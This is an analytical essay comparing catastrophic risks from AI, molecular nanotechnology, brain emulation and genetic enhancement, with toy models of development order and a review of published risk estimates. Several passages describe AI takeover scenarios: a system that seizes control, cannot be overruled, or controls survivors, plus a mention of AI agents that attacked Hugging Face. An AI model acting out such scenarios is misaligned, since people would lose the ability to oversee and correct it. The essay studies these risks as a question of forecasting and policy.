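Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology. People would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and once they had, it could help with the dangers of nanotechnology, in particular by shortening the period between the first destructive replicators and adequate defences. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence and might even increase them. Nanofactories could produce vast numbers of computers, and with enough computing power developers can build AI by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. But nanotechnology would also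 make it much easier to scan brains, so Bostrom allowed that anyone who wanted emulation before AI might want nanotechnology first as well.

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI and nanotechnology each have a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of control. Suppose also that if AI comes first and people keep control of it, it cuts the risk from nanotechnology to 2%.

| Order | Calculation | Total risk |
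|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology first | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 | 19% |
| AI first | 1 − 0.9 × 0.98 | 12% |
| AI first, but rushed, which doubles its own risk | 1 − 0.8 × 0.98 | 22% |

Developing AI before the other technologies is better, unless developers have to rush to do it. *differential technological development some early thinking* applied a simple model to survey results and found that speeding up AI could easily reduce the overall risk of extreme catastrophes, but that different guesses for a few numbers could reverse this result.

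There is currently no need to rush to build superintelligence before other dangerous technologies arrive. Snodin's 2022 estimate implies that nanotechnology has only about a 0.25% chance of arriving in any given year before 2040. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an extra year before superintelligence might reduce total risk even if those technologies kept advancing, because AI is probably the most dangerous single step. The paper does not recommend waiting for centuries, because AI safety research would bring diminishing gains, and eventually each further year would add more danger from technologies such as self-replicating machines than it removed from AI.

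The most serious objection to relying on AI for protection is that AI may be able to help an attacker long before it can run a worldwide defence. Chan and colleagues warn that models with dangerous biological abilities could arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse. Something similar could happen in nanotechnology if AI worked out how to build a replicator while the defences were still only designs. And people might no longer be able to overrule an AI system that could police every laboratory and patch of soil on Earth, in which case they would have lost control even though the system protected them from nanotechnology.

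### How much AI would speed up everything else

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers whether AI could compress a century of progress into a decade. The century to 2025 produced penicillin, jet aircraft and the atomic bomb. If every field sped up equally, all the technologies in this comparison might arrive soon after advanced AI.

AI is unlikely to speed up the other technologies equally, because it can help much more with some kinds of work than with others. It can read papers, design molecules and analyse data as fast as its computers allow, but running experiments, building factories and growing organisms would still take time. Chan and colleagues think AI could bring forward some technologies, including atom-by-atom manufacturing, by years or decades. But they also say that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because people would still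 have to run experiments, create supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulations.

The effect is easy to calculate for a project that alternates between design and physical work:

time with AI = (design time / design speed-up) + (physical time / physical speed-up)

Suppose a technology is 40 years away, with 30 years of design and 10 of experiments and construction. If AI makes the design work 100 times faster and the physical work twice as fast, the project takes 0.3 + 5 = 5.3 years. Making the design work instant would then save less than four months, while doubling the speed of the physical work again would save two and a half years. A good enough simulation can replace an experiment, which turns some of the physical work into design work, but researchers will still need some experiments to find out whether the simulation is good enough.

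AI might bring forward the date of a **molecular factory** more than that of any other technology. Much of the remaining work is design, and AI could test millions of possible machine parts by simulation. But engineers would have to use each generation of machines to build the next. If there were five generations and each took a year to build and correct, the work would take five years however quickly AI produced the designs. After that, the factories might multiply within months. If molecular factories are physically possible, they could therefore arrive within a decade or so of superintelligence, rather than next century as expected.

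The online estimate of what emulations would cost also puts the gap between AGI and the first emulation of a scanned human brain at about six months if superintelligent AI helps, roughly $10 billion is available and everything works at the first attempt, but a year or more is more realistic. AI could trace the neurons at almost no cost. People or robots would still have to cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks, treat each one chemically and photograph it, which would take about 16,000 microscopes a year. Neurons grown for experiments on learning also need one to three months to mature, and researchers would want to test the whole process on a mouse first.

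Even a year seems too short to develop an emulation that anyone could trust with power. Because scanning destroys the brain, a team that found it had missed some important protein would have to start again with another person. Checking that the emulation did not slowly drift would also take time, since at five times human speed, observing ten years of its life would take two years.

AI could improve polygenic scores and might make it possible to produce eggs reliably from stem cells. But it could not do much to shorten pregnancy and childhood, so children born using these techniques would still need about 18 years to grow up. An intelligence explosion that lasted a year and a half would end long before any of them reached adulthood. AI could avoid this delay only by finding a way to enhance adults, which would be a different technology.

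This unevenness affects safety as well as timing. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Mirror bacteria would be worse, because a defence would have to protect wild plants and animals too. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are more evenly matched, since AI can write an attack and a fix at similar speeds. AI is therefore most likely to help threats outpace defences where only the threat can spread by itself.

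### The odds on which comes first

Forecasts for two technologies can overlap even when one looks much closer than the other. Suppose that the faster one has a median wait of 10 years and the slower one 40 years. Suppose also that each has the same chance of arriving in every year until it does. Then:

chance that the slower one arrives first = 10 / (10 + 40) = 20%

In any short period, the faster technology is four times as likely to arrive as the slower one, so it has a four-in-five chance of coming first. Applying this to AGI in the mid-2030s and emulation in the mid-2060s would give emulation a one-in-five chance of arriving first.

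A constant yearly chance would give human brain emulation, the slower technology, an 8% chance of arriving within five years. That is too high, because it ignores how much work remains. A constant chance might be reasonable for a technology that needs a single lucky discovery, but human emulation would have to follow faithful emulations of a fly's brain and then a mouse's, and then a way to scan and model a brain more than a thousand times larger.

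In the next table, the slower technology develops in stages that must be completed one after another. Each stage has the same constant yearly chance of completion, set so that the median total wait is still 40 years.

| Stages remaining | Chance it arrives within five years | Chance it arrives before the faster technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 8 | Under 0.01% | 8% |

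If the slower technology were certain to take 40 years, its chance of coming first would be about 6%, the chance that the faster one takes longer than 40 years. So the more stages a technology has left, the more its chance of coming first depends on setbacks in AI development rather than on a breakthrough of its own.

These sums treat the two technologies as independent, which they are not. A world war or an economic collapse could delay both. AI that falls short of AGI will speed up neuroscience and protein design, but so far it has also sped up AI research, so it is unclear whether it will help the other technologies catch up.

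### If AI stopped

A long halt in AI progress could change which technology comes first. If governments halted AI completely for ten years while a four-stage technology continued as before, that technology's chance of arriving first would rise from 11% to 21%. A 30-year halt would raise it to 54%. The pauses of 2026, which lasted weeks, make almost no difference.

If AI progress stalled involuntarily, advances in other fields might eventually restart it. Researchers whose current methods had stopped working would have a strong reason to look to the brain for new ones, and they might find them in work intended for emulation. Genetic enhancement would be less likely to restart AI progress directly. But if the stall lasted into the 2060s, enhanced people could arrive before superintelligence, which is the order Bostrom prefers, without anyone having planned it.

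An enforced halt to AI development would also slow brain emulation if governments restricted the powerful computers that emulation needs. Without that restriction, emulation research might produce a brain-like AI. Nanofactories that could make computers in secret would make the halt much harder to enforce. Embryo selection could continue almost unaffected, since it does not need AI data centres.

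A 30-year halt would have to survive changes of government in every major power, and it would become harder to maintain if better software let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers. Bostrom argued that states might be justified in using force against a country that refused to restrict an extremely dangerous technology. An alliance able to inspect every country's computers and attack those that refused might keep the world safe from AI, but it could also become a singleton that nobody could remove. A halt of a few years would need less power to enforce. AI would probably still come first, but developers would have more time to make it safe.

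## Published estimates that compare the technologies

Arrival dates alone do not show which technology is most dangerous, but a few surveys and one well-known book estimate the risks from several technologies. Nearly all of them estimate the chance of mass death or extinction, which is easier to define than loss of control.

### Nanotechnology and AI in 2008

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group that Bostrom directed, held a conference on global catastrophic risks. Reason's *The End of Humanity* reports that the speakers' topics included pandemics, asteroids and gamma-ray bursts. Participants were asked in an informal questionnaire for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100 (Sandberg and Bostrom, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, 2008).

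Participants gave the highest median probability of human extinction, 5%, to both molecular nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI. The medians were 2% for the biggest engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear war and 0.5% for a nanotechnology accident. Participants thought nanotechnology weapons were more likely than AI to kill at least a million people (25% against 10%). For AI, the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction were both 5%, which suggests that participants expected an AI disaster on that scale to kill everyone.

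The answers do not fit together well. The median for extinction through all wars was 4%, less than the 5% for nanotechnology weapons alone. Both could be right only if those weapons could also cause extinction outside war, for example through terrorism. Sandberg and Bostrom do not state how many people answered. They also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. They advise treating the results with caution.

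The questionnaire had no line for loss of control, but several participants wrote in totalitarian world government as a risk it had missed.

### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the same institute, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with people's, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he counted nanotechnology only within an "other" category, at 1 in 50, along with dystopian scenarios, aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments.

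Ord's figures come closer to measuring loss of control than the Oxford survey's, because he counts permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. His discussion of AI concentrates on a system that seizes control, but he also mentions a gradual shift to a future run by AI and the deliberate misuse of AI. It is unclear whether his 1 in 10 estimate for AI includes these two scenarios. If it doesn't, his total for AI should be higher.

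He warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI estimate were three times too high and the engineered pandemic estimate three times too low, the correct figures would be 1 in 30 for AI and 1 in 10 for pandemics, which reverses their order. *Exaggerating the risks* argues that he gives too little support for the pandemic figure in particular.

In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that none of the probabilities had changed much. He thought the risk from nuclear war had risen and the risk from climate change had fallen, but he saw no clear direction for the risk from AI. He was worried by competition between the largest technology companies, but reassured that language models had read a great deal about human values and were not inherently agents. The point about agents is now much less reassuring, because companies have since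 turned language models into agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

### Experts and superforecasters

The most careful comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then experts and superforecasters discussed them in separate groups, and finally they debated them in mixed groups. They considered 59 questions and could earn money for persuading others.

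| Cause | Oxford survey, 2008: extinction by 2100 | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Tournament experts, 2022: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Molecular nanotechnology | 5% (weapons) | Part of a 2% category | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3.3% | Not in main tournament | Not in main tournament |
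| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 19% | About 16% | 6% | 1% |

The main tournament left out extinction by engineered pathogens because its funders feared that discussing it would spread dangerous ideas. Superforecasters separately put that risk at 0.01%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI, measured in percentage points. But the proportional gap was about the same for AI and nuclear war, with experts rating extinction from either as seven or eight times as likely as superforecasters did. People who gave high figures for one danger also tended to give high figures for the others, so much of the disagreement may have been about how pessimistic to be in general.

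The two groups agreed much more closely on the ranking. Both thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, the same ratio as in 2008. But for a catastrophe short of extinction, superforecasters ranked nuclear war first, at 4%, compared with about 2% for AI.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the groups still disagreed after four months of discussion, partly because they had different expectations of how powerful AI would become. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070.

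Forecasting closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, researchers could score 38 of the shorter-term questions. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters' figure for AI would therefore probably be higher today. However, accuracy on short-term questions is weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

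### Why nanotechnology dropped off the lists

AI rose to the top of these lists mainly because nanotechnology dropped off them. Nanotechnology was in joint first place in the 2008 Oxford estimates, but it was only one of five items in Ord's "other" category, and the 2022 tournament published no figure for it. The probability for AI did not rise steadily. The Oxford participants gave it 5%, and the tournament's experts gave it 3%. Ord's 10% is higher, but it is one person's estimate and covers more than extinction.

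In 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation, which funds research on threats to humanity, still included both artificial intelligence and nanotechnology in a list of 12 major risks. According to *Artificial intelligence and nanotechnology 'threaten civilisation'*, the foundation warned that atomically precise manufacturing could make large arsenals easy to build.

There was good evidence for moving nanotechnology down. Laboratories made little progress towards a nanofactory after 2008, while AI improved greatly. If Snodin's median date of 2110 is about right, most of the danger from nanotechnology falls after the period the surveys cover. But slow progress only makes nanofactories less likely to arrive soon, not safer if they do. Drexler and Phoenix's argument against accidental grey goo cannot explain the change, because they published it four years before the Oxford survey. It may explain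 why the survey's participants already rated a nanotechnology accident as much less likely than nanotechnology weapons to cause extinction.

The interests of the people involved also mattered. Bostrom, Sandberg and Ord all worked at the same institute, and the foundation's report, *12 Risks with infinite impact*, names both Ord and Sandberg. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a priority. When a community loses interest in a technology, it stops asking about it, so nobody records a lower estimate. The evidence justified a lower figure for nanotechnology, but the figure is missing because the organisers chose not to ask for one.

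### Estimates for AI alone

Estimates for AI alone differ even more, partly because they describe different events. In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI, put the chance that a race to AGI would end in loss of control at over 90%. These figures do not directly conflict, because Tegmark's applies only if the race goes ahead, and because people could lose control without dying.

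The 2023 survey of AI researchers combined the two outcomes in one question. The median answer for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. Other participants answered a version limited to such outcomes caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the higher median must come from either the wording or the difference between the two groups.

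MIT's more recent *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes closer to the subject of control. It reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue. The concentration of power was among the five risks with the most severe expected harm, and its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe stayed above 10% when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical precautions. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" was a separate category.

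These percentages are not comparable with Ord's, because MIT's definition of a catastrophe includes any event that costs more than $100 billion, such as Hurricane Katrina. Even a severe concentration of power by 2030 might be reversible.

The World Economic Forum covers a wider range of risks but ranks them without giving probabilities. Its 2025 survey ranked harm from AI 31st over the next two years and sixth over the next ten, according to the Forum's *We asked experts about the greatest risks facing the world*.

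Experts' answers also vary with how familiar they are with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because learning about the subject makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to study it.

### How far to trust the numbers

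The format of a question can affect an estimate more than the respondent's knowledge does. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes how the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 and got a median answer of 5%. In a follow-up, the Institute gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

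One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since most experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But the tournament's background material on AI showed participants seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

The experts were not a representative sample either. They volunteered for months of unusual work, and 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Those who stayed may have taken extreme risks more seriously than their colleagues did.

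Forecasters normally improve by comparing their predictions with what happened. Feedback on existential risk comes slowly, and good short-term substitutes are hard to find (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*). Ezra Karger, who led the work on the tournament, also says that researchers do not know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events (80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

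*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not rely on such forecasts of extinction from AI. This is persuasive about the size of the estimates, because a government that spent in proportion to them would spend eight times as much on AI if it believed the tournament's experts rather than the superforecasters.

The rankings are somewhat more reliable, because a pessimistic temperament or a misleading question tends to push all of a person's estimates in the same direction. But the technology ranked first is also the one whose risk people are most likely to have exaggerated. Suppose two dangers each have a true probability of 1%, and each estimate is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low. The danger at the top of the list will appear to have a probability of 3% in three cases out of four. With six such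 dangers, this will happen 98% of the time.

### Deaths and control

Estimates of extinction risk probably understate the risk of losing control to AI more than they understate that risk for pathogens. Some tournament participants argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult and that an AI system would gain little by hunting down people in remote places. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would cause extinction, but an AI system could still control the survivors, which a pathogen could not do. Forecasters asked about loss of control would therefore probably rate AI as riskier than engineered pandemics by a wider margin.

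In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical about the danger from AI and 11 worried about it. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes questions about a wider range of outcomes, including falls in population and very low well-being, but even these questions do not measure who makes the decisions.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes Ord's 16% as an estimate of extinction and calls it 16 times higher than the superforecasters' 1%. But Ord also counts disasters that leave people alive, which explains some of the difference.

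### Counting the same disaster twice

Comparisons are even harder when one technology causes a disaster through another. A superintelligent system might design a pathogen, or build nanofactories and use the weapons they produce to take over. A survey that lists AI and nanotechnology separately needs a rule for how to classify such cases, or each participant will have to invent one.

As an invented example, suppose that the chance of a permanent loss of control is 4% from AI without nanotechnology, 3% from nanotechnology without AI, and 3% from AI that uses nanotechnology. Suppose also that at most one of these disasters can happen. The total risk is then 10%, whether people attribute the third disaster to AI or to nanotechnology.

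| Where the joint disaster counts | AI | Nanotechnology | Apparent total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under nanotechnology only | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Under AI only | 7% | 3% | 10% |
| Under both | 7% | 6% | 13% |

Whether nanotechnology or AI ranks first depends on which one the joint disaster is counted under, even though the estimated probability of each disaster stays the same. If it is counted under both, adding the two figures overstates the total by three percentage points.

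Without dangerously capable AI, the joint disaster could not happen, and the risk would fall by seven points. Without nanotechnology, the risk would fall by at most six points, and probably by less, because an AI system without nanofactories might find another weapon. This supports counting most joint disasters under AI, if the AI chose the weapon. If people used AI only to design a pathogen they already wanted to release, a ban on either technology might have stopped them.

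### Technologies without an estimate

None of these comparisons has a separate estimate for whole-brain emulation, neural implants or genetic enhancement. The Oxford participants mentioned cognitive enhancement only in their policy suggestions. Some wanted governments to avoid funding it, along with nanotechnology and AI, while others wanted crash programmes to get all three into the right hands first.

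Caplan's and 80,000 Hours' estimates for lasting totalitarianism have some bearing on implants, but neither shows how much of the risk would come from implants. Ord includes dystopian scenarios in his category of "other" risks but gives no separate figure for them.

The lack of an estimate for a technology does not mean that its risk was judged to be zero. Neither the Oxford survey nor the tournament included a separate estimate for mirror bacteria, and the scientists' warning about them came two years after the tournament.
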